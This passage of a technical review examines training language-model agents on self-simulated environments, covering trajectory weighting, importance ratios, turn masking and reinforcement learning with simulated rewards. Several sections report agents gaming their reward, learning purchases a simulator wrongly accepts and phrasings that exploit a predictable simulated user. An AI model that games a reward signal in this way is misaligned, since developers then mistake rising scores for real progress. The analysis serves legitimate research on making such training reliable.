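On these figures, the low-data Twenty Questions agent has eight times as many real games for validation as for training. Its reward rose from 1.01 to 2.90 when Verma and colleagues applied weighting to the real data alone, but much of that increase could come from the extra games. They did not include a control agent trained on the validation trajectories without weights. The gains from adding simulated data to weighted real data are more trustworthy, because the two methods being compared both use the validation set.

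The weights also seem close to uniform. Of the two simulated shopping trips from earlier, the good one (+5.2%) counts only about 8% more than the bad one (−2.8%). If most weights differ from uniform by about 5%, the effective sample size falls by 0.25%. Such small differences seem unlikely to raise the WebShop reward from 0.23 to 0.40 by themselves, although two examples may not be typical.

The need for validation data also limits where BOOST is useful. A developer must already have real trajectories from the categories in which the agent will work, but self-simulated data is most attractive when those trajectories are hard to get.

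The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters. A stronger model would probably write fewer impossible pages, so the weights would have less to correct.

### Do the weights track drift?

Verma and colleagues compared each simulated trajectory's change in weight with its average embedding distance from the ten nearest real trajectories. The correlation was −0.26 in Twenty Questions, −0.49 in Car Dealer and −0.10 in WebShop. Trajectories that resembled real ones tended to gain weight, but distance accounts for only 7%, 24% and 1% of the variation in weight change. The correlation was weakest in WebShop, where one could measure drift directly by replay.

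Distance is also an imperfect measure of drift, because in WebShop it includes the difference between GPT-4's choices and Llama's. A page with one wrong price may have almost the same embedding as the true page.

Some simulated trajectories gained weight and some real ones lost it, so the weights do not simply favour real data over simulated data. In Car Dealer, adding simulated data also changed how the real negotiations were weighted. Among these, 36.2% of those with low weights moved to high weights, and 88% of those with high weights kept them. Verma and colleagues suggest that the simulated data helped BOOST identify useful negotiations that it had weighted too low. Some weights would also change between two runs with different random seeds, but the paper does not report that comparison.

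### One weight for five turns

Verma and colleagues intend BOOST to discount poor continuations, but it gives each trajectory a single weight, so it discounts the beginning equally. In the bad shopping trip, the sensible opening search and the mistaken purchase both kept 97.2% of their weight. Verma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call weighting individual turns a natural next step.

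An agent might imitate the actions in a simulated five-turn trajectory in which only turns 1, 2 and 4 are sound.

| Turn | Action | Trajectory weight | Cut-off | Per-turn weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the requested shirt | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Open a listed shirt that fits the request | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Click on a size the page doesn't offer | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Click on the requested colour | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
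| 5 | Buy the shirt without the right size | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| | **Total weight on sound turns** | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| | **Total weight on bad turns** | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Without weighting, the three sound actions have a total weight of 3 and the two mistakes have a total weight of 2. A trajectory weight shrinks both totals by the same factor, so the ratio stays at three to two. It can shift influence towards better trajectories, but it can't separate good turns from bad ones within a trajectory. A cut-off after turn 2 removes both mistakes but also loses one sound action. Perfect per-turn weights would remove both mistakes and keep all three sound actions.

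The three methods also need different information. A trajectory weight requires one judgement about the whole episode, a cut-off requires the position of the first serious error, and per-turn weights require a correct judgement of every turn. If a developer puts the cut-off one turn too late, the agent learns to click on the missing size.

Monte Carlo training makes this harder because the target for each turn is the sum of the rewards that follow. If the trip ends with a score of zero, the good search at turn 1 has a target of zero. Setting the weights of turns 3 to 5 to zero does not change that target. The developer would also have to replace the later rewards with an estimate of how well the trip would have gone from turn 2 onwards.

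### Evidence for an early cut-off

In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) used text-adventure games to test how much simulated text is worth keeping. A teacher model could read the records of its earlier attempts at a game, and a copy of the same model, the student, trained on the teacher's choices without seeing those records. All the training examples began from recorded histories, and in two versions a language model simulated what happened next.

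In the game Detective, the student gained more from shorter synthetic trajectories. With up to 100 decisions and a simulated observation after each, it gained 19.2% of the teacher's advantage over the untrained model. That share rose to 68.1% with two decisions and one simulated observation between them, and to 86.7% with one decision and no simulated observation.

The two shorter versions were tested on five games. The single-decision version kept 83.8% of the advantage on average, against 57.3% for the two-decision version. But in Acorncourt, the two-decision version, which includes a simulated observation, did about twice as well and its student beat the teacher, so simulated text can help in some games. Less simulation was usually better, but the results cover only this teacher, and the long version was tested on just one game.

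### Why exact weights become unstable

Probability theory gives a formula for the correct weight of each turn. The agent's action at turn $t$ follows $t-1$ observations from the simulator. To make the simulated data count as if the real environment had produced it, a developer would multiply the loss at that turn by

$$W_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \frac{P(o_k \mid s_k, a_k)}{\hat P(o_k \mid s_k, a_k)}$$

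This is the ratio of real to simulated probability for everything the agent has read so far. Statisticians call such factors importance ratios.

In WebShop, each action has one correct page. The factor for a wrong page is zero, so every later turn also has a weight of zero. The exact method therefore cuts each trajectory off at the first wrong page, even if the error is harmless. The factor for a correct page is $1/\hat P$, which can be large. If the simulator writes the right results page only once in a hundred attempts, a trajectory with that page gets a weight of 100.

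In an environment with some randomness, such as a negotiation, the product of the factors becomes extreme more gradually. If each factor is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chance, the product after ten observations can range from about 0.001 to 58. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance of such a product is 14.4 after eight steps, 256 after 16 and 5.8 billion after 64. For weights with an average of 1, the effective sample size is roughly the number of trajectories divided by one plus the variance. A thousand trajectories therefore have an effective sample size of about 65 after eight steps and four after 16.

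The developer would also need to know $P$, the real environment's probabilities, but a developer who already knew these for a shop or a customer would have little need for a simulator.

Most recent work on importance ratios addresses a different mismatch, which arises in reinforcement learning when the policy changes after generating its training data. The ratios then compare the new and old policies' probabilities for the same text. The multiplication problem is the same, and researchers have proposed several ways to limit it.

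*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) compares three ratios. The product over the whole sequence is unbiased but has high variance. The ratio for a single token has low variance but ignores how the earlier text has changed. The product up to the current token, which resembles $W_t$, corrects for changes in the earlier text and avoids unnecessary variance from later tokens.

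Another remedy is a geometric mean, which takes the $T$-th root of a product of $T$ ratios. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) shows that if the logarithm of every ratio lies between $-L$ and $L$, the product can range from $e^{-LT}$ to $e^{LT}$, but the geometric mean stays between $e^{-L}$ and $e^{L}$. With $L = 0.1$ and $T = 100$ tokens, the product can reach 22,000, while the mean cannot exceed 1.11.

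But the root also hides single errors. If four turns have a ratio of 1 and a fifth has a ratio of 0.01, the product is 0.01 but the geometric mean over the five turns is 0.40. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2025) avoid this by taking a separate geometric mean for each turn, so an extreme turn does not affect the others' ratios. They also clip the ratios, which stops a turn from influencing training once its ratio moves too far from 1. They developed the method after a search agent's training collapsed between steps 250 and 300, when its tool calls stopped following the required format.

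*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) finds that, in common settings, clipping keeps training stable and the importance ratio isn't needed. That makes sense when the old and new policies are similar. But a simulator that invents products can be very different from the real shop, so dropping the ratio there would leave the main error uncorrected.

### Weighting or masking single turns

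Most methods that treat turns separately select the turns worth imitating and mask the others by setting their loss to zero, without estimating probabilities. The experiments below do not use self-simulated data. Most of the masking methods use recordings of software agents in real terminals, where the observations are true.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed recorded trajectories to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair software. Claude 4 Sonnet marked each step of the failed trajectories as good, unnecessary or harmful. The model trained on every step except the harmful ones, which stayed in the history so that it could learn to recover from them.

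| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 trajectories | 28.5% |
| Only the 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| All 10,000, with harmful steps masked in the failures | 32.2% |
| All 10,000, with harmful steps masked in both sets | 29.4% |

Masking beat dropping the failures by 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 2.3, even though Claude was a poor judge of harmful steps. It found only 28% of the steps that human labelers marked as harmful, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not, according to the same labels. These false alarms may explain why masking the successful trajectories as well made the result worse. In the five-turn example, a judge that finds 28% of bad turns would leave an average weight of 1.44 on the two mistakes, compared with the ideal of zero.

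Looking for error messages takes less compute. *Let It Flow* (2025) removes the loss from any turn that causes a tool error. *SWE-Lego* (2026) searches terminal output for error messages, masks the actions that caused them and reports a gain of more than two points. In *SWE-Mirror* (2025), masking such turns worked better than deleting them, probably because deletion also removes the mistake that the next action corrects.

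*RSI-Prime* (2026) found no such benefit. Training on full trajectories gave an overall score of 45.61, masking failed tool calls gave 45.12, and masking individual steps gave 43.21. The best method scored 48.24 by selecting whole decisions, each of which can include analysis, a choice and its execution over several messages. It kept about as much text as masking individual steps did (75% and 77%), so the difference in score came from which text was masked. A single turn may be too small a unit when the reason for an action is in an earlier message.

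Error messages are also a poor guide to bad turns in simulated data. If a simulator wrongly accepts a command, it writes no error message, and the mask leaves the bad turn in. A simulator can also reply correctly but record the wrong change to the data, and a mask that relies on the replies would miss that turn too. For calls that should make one change, Liu and colleagues found this mismatch in 60% of GPT-5.4's errors and all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but only 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

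Other methods calculate weights from the model's own probabilities. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to turns where the model had low confidence. In one failed trajectory, confidence dropped at turns 10 and 11, where the agent went wrong. Adding the turn weights raised the average reward on unfamiliar tasks from 89.3 to 90.1 in ALFWorld and from 63.9 to 64.5 in SciWorld. These gains are about as large as the variation between training runs.

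Low confidence would probably be a weak signal of drift when one model plays the agent and the game, because the model may be confident both when it chooses a wrong command and when it writes the game's reply saying the command worked.

An episode's outcome doesn't reliably show which of its turns were good, either. *SMOPD* (2026) points out that a good turn can occur in a failed trajectory and that an agent can recover from a bad one. Applying one outcome score to all the middle turns can therefore add noise. Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found an example of this in *DRIFT*, a method whose name is unrelated to simulator drift. Their model tries a maths problem repeatedly until it gets the answer right, and each trajectory gets a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Every attempt before the last is wrong, so giving all the attempts the same high weight teaches the model to repeat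 wrong answers. Training only on the final attempt worked better.

Two methods check individual turns more directly. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025), a stronger teacher model monitors the agent in the environment, marks each mistaken action and adds a correction. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) starts with turns where a teacher and a student disagree strongly, then runs paired continuations from a selected turn to test whether the teacher's advice improves the outcome. For self-simulated data, such continuations would be informative only in the real environment, because the simulator could repeat its original mistake.

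BOOST could in principle learn per-turn weights from its existing signal. The loss on a trajectory combines the losses on its turns, so phase 4 could compare the two policies turn by turn instead of adding up the differences. The head would need an embedding for each turn, and the same validation set would have to determine many more weights. Low-data WebShop, with seven turns per trajectory, would need about 5,000 weights instead of 720.

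## Reinforcement learning on simulated feedback

BOOST learns weights for a fixed set of trajectories, so a false success remains one example among many. In online reinforcement learning, the agent keeps producing new trajectories and repeats whatever the simulator rewarded. If the simulator rewards a false success, the next batch may contain more of the same kind.

Let $J$ be the share of episodes whose actions would succeed in the real environment, and $\hat J$ the share that the simulator scores as successes. The two differ by the shares of false successes $F_+$ and false failures $F_-$:

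$$\hat J = J + F_+ - F_-$$

Training raises $\hat J$. The agent can achieve this by solving more tasks, but also by finding actions that the simulator wrongly accepts.

Both happened in the simulated WebShop of Mao and colleagues, where the agent and the simulator were separate models. Between updates 30 and 75, false successes rose from 37 to 131 per 1,024 episodes, while false failures hardly changed. The simulator therefore overstated the agent's success rate by 2.8 percentage points at update 30 and 11.6 at update 75.

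### How one wrong verdict changes a group

GRPO scores each attempt by its group-relative advantage, $(r_i - \mu)/\sigma$. Because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the whole group's rewards, one wrong verdict can change every attempt's score.

Suppose an agent tries a task eight times and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the success scores $(1-0.125)/0.331$, or +2.65. If the simulator also accepts one of the failed attempts, every score changes:

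| Attempt | Correct verdicts | One false success |
|---|---|---|
| The real success | +2.65 | +1.73 |
| The failure that the simulator accepts | −0.38 | +1.73 |
| Each of the other six failures | −0.38 | −0.58 |

The agent now learns the wrong purchase as strongly as the right one, and the right one gets about a third less credit than before. Mao and colleagues call the average absolute change in a group's scores its *advantage error*. It is 0.53 in this example, and the median was 0.68 among the groups in their experiments where a wrong verdict changed the scores. (They weight attempts by their number of actions, so their scores differ slightly from those in the table.)

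If a share $p$ of the attempts earn a reward, each of those attempts scores $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so rarer successes score higher. False successes are therefore most harmful on tasks the agent cannot yet solve. When all eight attempts fail and the simulator accepts one of them, that attempt scores +2.65, and the agent has no real success to learn from. If the simulator wrongly rejects the only real success in a group (a false failure), all eight rewards are equal, so every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from solving the task.

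### Mixing real and simulated practice

Mao and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B shopping agent for 150 updates, with 16 tasks per update and eight attempts per task. For each group of eight attempts, either the real WebShop program or the simulator supplied all the pages and the final reward. The table gives the percentage of 200 test tasks that the agent solved in the real WebShop after 90, 120 and 150 updates.

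| Training schedule | Groups in the real shop | 90 | 120 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shop only | 2,400 | 66.0 | 65.0 | 63.5 |
| Simulator only | 0 | 41.5 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| Random half real from the start | 1,200 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Real for 75 updates, then simulator | 1,200 | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.5 |
| Simulator for 75 updates, then real | 1,200 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Real for 30 updates, then a shrinking real share | 1,440 | 57.5 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
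| Real for 30 updates, then a growing real share | 1,440 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| Real for 30 updates, then a random half real | 1,440 | 59.5 | 52.5 | 68.5 |

Training in the simulator alone improved the agent, which solved 29.5% of the tasks after 30 updates and 56.5% after 150, even though it had also learned to make more false purchases. But it trailed the agent trained in the real shop at every checkpoint, by 3.5 to 24.5 percentage points.

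The three schedules that began with 30 real updates and then mixed the two sources finished highest, at 64.5% to 68.5%. Mao and colleagues conclude that real and simulated feedback complement each other. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that simulation alone falls short. Each schedule ran with one random seed, and a success rate near 60% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The best schedule scored 52.5% at update 120 and 68.5% at update 150, so its final score may depend heavily on when training stopped. The agent trained only in the real shop had also reached 66.0% by update 90, when it had used the same 1,440 real groups.

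One shopping task shows how the two kinds of training might complement each other. The customer wants a machine-washable women's shirt in cranberry, size medium. The agent trained in the real shop spends most of its 15 actions searching and runs out before it can buy a shirt. The simulator-trained agent opens a suitable shirt on its second action and has chosen every option by its fifth, but then keeps clicking the same options until it runs out of actions. The agent trained on both buys the shirt on its sixth action and receives the maximum score.

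### Real rewards and real histories

The schedules change the pages and the rewards together. To separate their effects, Mao and colleagues took the agent after 75 updates in the simulator and continued training it in several ways, giving a random half of the groups some real information.

The *history treatment* is the most informative of these for studying drift. Whenever the agent acts, the real shop executes the same action. Before the simulator writes the next page, the program replaces the simulated pages in its context with the real ones. The simulator always predicts from a true history, as in a test of one-step fidelity, so it cannot build on its own earlier mistakes. The agent still sees only the simulated pages, and the simulator still determines the reward.

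| Real information in half of the groups | 90 | 120 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (simulator only) | 41.5 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| History for the simulator | 55.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| Final reward | 52.0 | 56.5 | 54.0 |
| History for the simulator and final reward | 50.5 | 59.0 | 55.0 |
| All pages and final reward | 54.5 | 59.0 | 63.5 |

The history treatment, which removes accumulated errors from the simulator's history, ended at 45.0%, 11.5 points below ordinary simulated training. If those errors were the main obstacle, removing them should have helped, but it did not by itself produce a better agent in this one run with seed 0. At update 90 the treatment was 14 points ahead, so its effect may have changed during training, or the runs may be noisy.

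One possible explanation, which Mao and colleagues did not test, is that the treatment gives the agent and the simulator different histories. Suppose the agent clicks on a product that the simulator invented. The real shop doesn't list that product, so its page stays the same, and the simulator must continue from a history in which the click did nothing. The agent may then see a page that does not follow from the one it just read. Each prediction could be closer to the real shop while the episode as a whole makes less sense to the agent.

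The history treatment also does not correct the wrong rewards. Another experiment started from an agent trained with the treatment up to update 150 and continued the treatment for 30 more updates. The agent reached 51.0% with simulated rewards and 60.0% with real rewards, with simulated pages in both cases.

They also corrected one type of reward error at a time, again with the history treatment in half of the groups. Correcting only false successes gave 60.5%, correcting only false failures gave 52.5%, and correcting both gave 55.0%. The last result is odd because those rewards were the most accurate of the three. With one seed per run, it is probably due to noise, and the lead from correcting only false successes may be partly noise too.

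Training on simulated pages with real rewards still did not match training with fully real interaction, which reached 63.5%. Mao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the simulated pages that the agent reads. In an earlier run, a simulated page offered different buttons from the real one in 456 of 512 episodes, but the final verdict was wrong in only 11. The agent still trained on the inaccurate pages, although most of them did not change the reward.

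### Choosing which episodes to check

A developer with limited access to the real environment can replay some simulated episodes there and replace the wrong rewards. Under GRPO, choosing the episodes whose verdicts are most likely to be wrong can waste replays. In one group, the agent bought women's shorts in all eight attempts, and each time the simulator accepted the purchase and the real shop rejected it. Correcting all eight verdicts would leave the rewards equal, so every score would stay at zero.

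Mao and colleagues instead check the groups where they expect the largest change in the scores. The procedure has four steps:

1. A small classifier reads each simulated episode and estimates the probability that its actions would succeed in the real shop.
2. A program uses these probabilities to draw 128 possible sets of real verdicts for each group.
3. For each set, it calculates how far the scores would move from their current values, then averages the results.
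4. The real shop checks the four groups with the highest averages, out of 16.

With eight attempts per group, the average is

$$\frac{1}{128 \times 8}\sum_{m}\sum_{i} |A_i - A_{i,m}|$$

where $A_i$ is the current score of attempt $i$ and $A_{i,m}$ is its score under the $m$-th set of possible real verdicts.

In one group that the method ranked highly, the customer wanted a 3.5-ounce product for seasoning meat or seafood, for under $20. Several attempts bought a suitable meat rub. Another bought a children's protein shake that the simulated page listed at $100, and the simulator accepted the purchase. A check lowered that attempt's score from +0.24 to −1.64. In another group, the simulator had rejected four correct purchases of a tuxedo-themed shirt, and a check changed their scores from negative to positive.

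The next table compares three ways to choose which quarter of the groups to check. Each cell gives success rates on the 200 test tasks and on a separate set of 500, after 120 updates.

| Groups checked | Starting after 75 simulated updates (one seed) | From the start (mean of three seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.5 / 55.0 | 61.2 / 61.9 |
| Most likely to contain errors | 59.5 / 58.2 | 60.7 / 60.0 |
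| Largest expected change in scores | 61.0 / 62.0 | 63.7 / 64.9 |

Choosing checks by expected change beat choosing them at random on both test sets in all three seeds from the start, by an average of 2.5 to 3 points. On the 200 tasks, even random checks scored about ten points higher than simulator-only training, which reached 51.5% at the same update with one seed. Having some real verdicts therefore seems to matter more than choosing them well.

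The method did not perform best in every comparison. When training started from the simulator-trained agent and only an eighth of the groups were checked, random selection scored 2.5 points higher on the 200 tasks. Mao and colleagues planned only one comparison on unused tasks in advance. It used a different way of processing rewards, and the method's 2-point gain could easily be due to chance.

The classifier also needs its own real data. Its 13,248 training examples required up to 99,197 actions in the real shop, about three times as many as the checks in a full training run. A version trained on 1,024 examples needed at most 7,686 actions and did at least as well from the start, though it was tested with only one seed.

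A rule that checked only for false successes would suit WebShop but not ALFWorld, where false failures were about twice as common. An agent trained on false failures would learn to avoid commands that work. Mao and colleagues did not train an agent on the ALFWorld episodes, so it is unclear how much damage this would do.

### Customers who always answer the same way

An agent can also exploit a simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares an agent trained with a simulated user at temperature 0.1, which makes replies nearly predictable, to one trained with a user at temperature 1.0. The agent with the predictable user earned higher rewards and earned them sooner. When other models played the user, that agent's performance declined, while the other agent's held up.

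According to *LOGIGEN*, this probably happened because the agent learned phrasings that drew favourable replies from one particular model. If so, a rising reward curve is poor evidence of progress. Varying the user's replies makes such phrasings less reliable, but it would not remove an error that the simulator makes at every temperature, such as accepting a cancellation that the airline forbids.

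### When simulated training matches real training

In some experiments, training on simulated feedback worked as well as training in the real environment, or better. Li and colleagues used Simia-RL to train a Qwen2.5-7B agent that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on simulated trajectories. They trained it on OfficeBench tasks that use one application, then tested it on tasks that use two or three. A stronger model, o4-mini, simulated the applications and judged each episode.

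| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues suggest that agents learned more from the simulator than from the real OfficeBench because the simulator's error messages were more informative. When an agent tries to schedule a meeting at a bad time, OfficeBench returns a short, fixed failure message. The simulator's message explains that the meeting overlaps with a lunch break, so the agent can choose another time and earn the reward.

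The simulator's advantage is small in absolute terms. Most of the published percentages are consistent with test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, which would make its lead about two tasks in one test and three in the other. On tau2-bench, reinforcement learning in the simulator added only 1.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. Li and colleagues did not compare this with training in the real environment because the benchmark needs a simulated customer anyway.

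DreamGym, from Chen, Zhao and colleagues' *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), offers broader evidence. Its environment simulator is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on recorded interactions. Before writing each observation, the simulator reasons about the action's likely effect, using the full history and similar turns from stored episodes. It also writes new variations of tasks on which the agent succeeds about half the time. An agent trained with GRPO learns little from tasks on which it always succeeds or always fails, because equal rewards give scores of zero.

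They trained three agents, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using GRPO and an older algorithm called PPO, which compares rewards with a learned estimate instead of a group mean. These are the average success rates of the three agents, with GRPO first and PPO second:

| Benchmark | 80,000 real turns | Simulator only | Simulator, then 5,000 real turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.4 / 64.1 | 63.8 / 61.2 | 72.5 / 67.9 |
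| ALFWorld | 72.0 / 67.0 | 66.5 / 61.3 | 74.4 / 67.4 |
| WebArena | 6.5 / 6.3 | 11.7 / 11.8 | 11.6 / 12.7 |

Simulated training was on par with real training in WebShop. Chen and colleagues say the same of ALFWorld, but there the simulator-trained agents scored lower in all six comparisons, by 5.6 points on average. After a short period of real training, the simulator-trained agents beat those trained on 80,000 real turns in nine of the 12 WebShop and ALFWorld comparisons.

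Simulation should help most on WebArena, a set of imitation websites that are slow to run and hard to reset. The success rate there nearly doubled but remained low. Chen and colleagues write that their agents exceed 30% on WebArena, but their results table has no score above 14.5%.

The simulator still depends on real data because it learned from recordings, but it seems to use that data more efficiently than direct imitation does. In WebShop, agents that imitated 20,000 recorded turns succeeded about 33% of the time, while an agent trained in a simulator built from 10,000 turns succeeded more than 50% of the time. Removing the reasoning step lowered WebShop success from 63.9% to 55.8%, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, found more false statements in the observations.

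These results don't rule out the exploitation that Mao and colleagues measured. Chen and colleagues report how the agents performed in the real environments, which is the most important test, but they don't report how many simulated successes were false. Their best results also came from agents that finished training on real feedback, which could have corrected habits that worked only in the simulator.

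### An agent trained by a copy of itself

The simulators in Simia-RL and DreamGym either have a different origin from the agent or have had extra training. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to self-simulation with a system called TRUSTEE. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B is the agent, and a separate copy of Qwen3-8B invents the tasks, plays the user, writes the tools' replies and judges the result. Training changes only the agent.

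The agent can still learn something because the copy that judges it has more information. The judge's prompt includes the user's real goal and the tool calls the task should require, while the agent sees only the conversation. The system also makes the tasks harder as the agent improves, with more tools, vaguer requests and stricter criteria.

Training raised the agent's score on all six tests. The largest gain was on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, from 39.9% to 46.4%, which is about 2.6 standard errors if the two results are independent. The other gains were between 1.8 and 2.6 points and could be due to chance. On tau2-bench's airline tasks, the increase from 24% to 26% corresponds to one task out of 50.

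Tang and colleagues tested the judge on 410 trajectories with independent labels. It accepted 93% of the correct ones, but 28% of all the trajectories it accepted were wrong according to the labels. Some of the labels were mistaken, and many of the trajectories contained deliberately inserted errors, so the rate of false successes during training may be different. A judge can evidently still train a better agent when a substantial share of the trajectories it accepts are wrong, at least over 200 updates with short episodes.

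When Tang and colleagues allowed longer episodes by raising the limits on user and tool turns from three to five, the multi-turn score fell from 46.4% to 44.3%. They attribute the drop to the models' limited ability to handle long interactions. That would fit growing drift, but the difference could be due to chance. With a limit of one turn of each kind, the score was clearly lower, at 35.9%.

A much larger simulator, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, gave worse results in seven of nine comparisons. Tang and colleagues suggest that compressing this model to save memory may have weakened it. A larger model also has no real tool replies to reproduce more accurately, because the tools in TRUSTEE exist only as written descriptions.

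### Models that answer their own searches

*SSRL* (Self-Search Reinforcement Learning), by Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes the closest case of one model in both roles. To answer a factual question, the model writes a search query, then writes the search results itself, and may search again before answering. The same model, which changes as it trains, writes all of this in one continuous stretch of text.

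The reward, however, comes from a separate program that compares the final answer with a real answer key and adds a small bonus for the correct format. Even if the model invents a false web page, it cannot make a wrong answer count as right. This removes the false successes that Mao and colleagues found, although a false page can still be rewarded if the final answer is correct.

The table shows average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks. In the third column, real search results replaced up to three of the results the trained model generated during testing. In the last column, a frozen copy of the original model wrote the search results throughout training.

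| Model | Before training | Trained on its own results | Same model with real search | Trained with a frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.7 | 35.2 | 41.9 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0 | 43.1 | 35.5 | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.7 | 26.0 | 32.8 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4 | 30.2 | 47.9 | 18.9 |

(For the last entry, Fan and colleagues print an average of 22.6, but their six scores average 18.9.)

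Every model improved by at least 11 points when it trained on its own search results. Part of this gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning on the questions. The two Llama models reached 26.5% and 38.6% when they trained without writing any searches, so self-search added about nine and four points, respectively. Self-search also beat two methods that trained these instruction-tuned models with a real search tool or a separate simulated one. For the base versions, it scored below the better of the two.

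Three of the four models did even better with real search results, so the habit of searching carried over to a real tool. Qwen2.5-7B gained nearly 18 points, which also shows how much information was missing from the results it had written for itself. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with real results, no matter how many it received. Fan and colleagues suggest that it had trouble using pages that differed from the ones it wrote.

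Training collapsed after about 100 steps when the frozen copy wrote the results. This is surprising because the copy starts with the same knowledge as the agent. The collapse might mean that the agent and the simulated environment need to change together. But the frozen version may also differ in other ways, since a separate model writes each result instead of continuing the agent's own text. Training with TRUSTEE's frozen copy did not collapse in this way.

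Fan and colleagues exclude the self-written results from the training loss, so the model practises searching and answering but not writing pages. This improved accuracy. The page-writing can still change, because both roles use the same parameters. *EnvACE* (2026) deliberately trains one model in both roles, alternating between acting and writing the environment's response. GRPO compares the results in each role against a separate baseline. Training the environment role could teach the model to write replies that make tasks easier, unless the reward for that role depends on accuracy.

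A further self-search experiment also removes the answer key. The model attempts each question several times and is rewarded for attempts that match its most common answer, so it supplies the searches, the results and the answers used for grading. Average accuracy rose further for all four models, from 35.2% to 56.1% for Llama-3.2-3B, although the models trained on questions from the same benchmarks used to test them. Fan and colleagues also found that training collapsed more often than with the answer key, and that the models relied too heavily on their internal knowledge. Real search results lowered the new Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 56.1% to 54.5%, although they had raised that of the version trained with the answer key from 35.2% to 41.9%.
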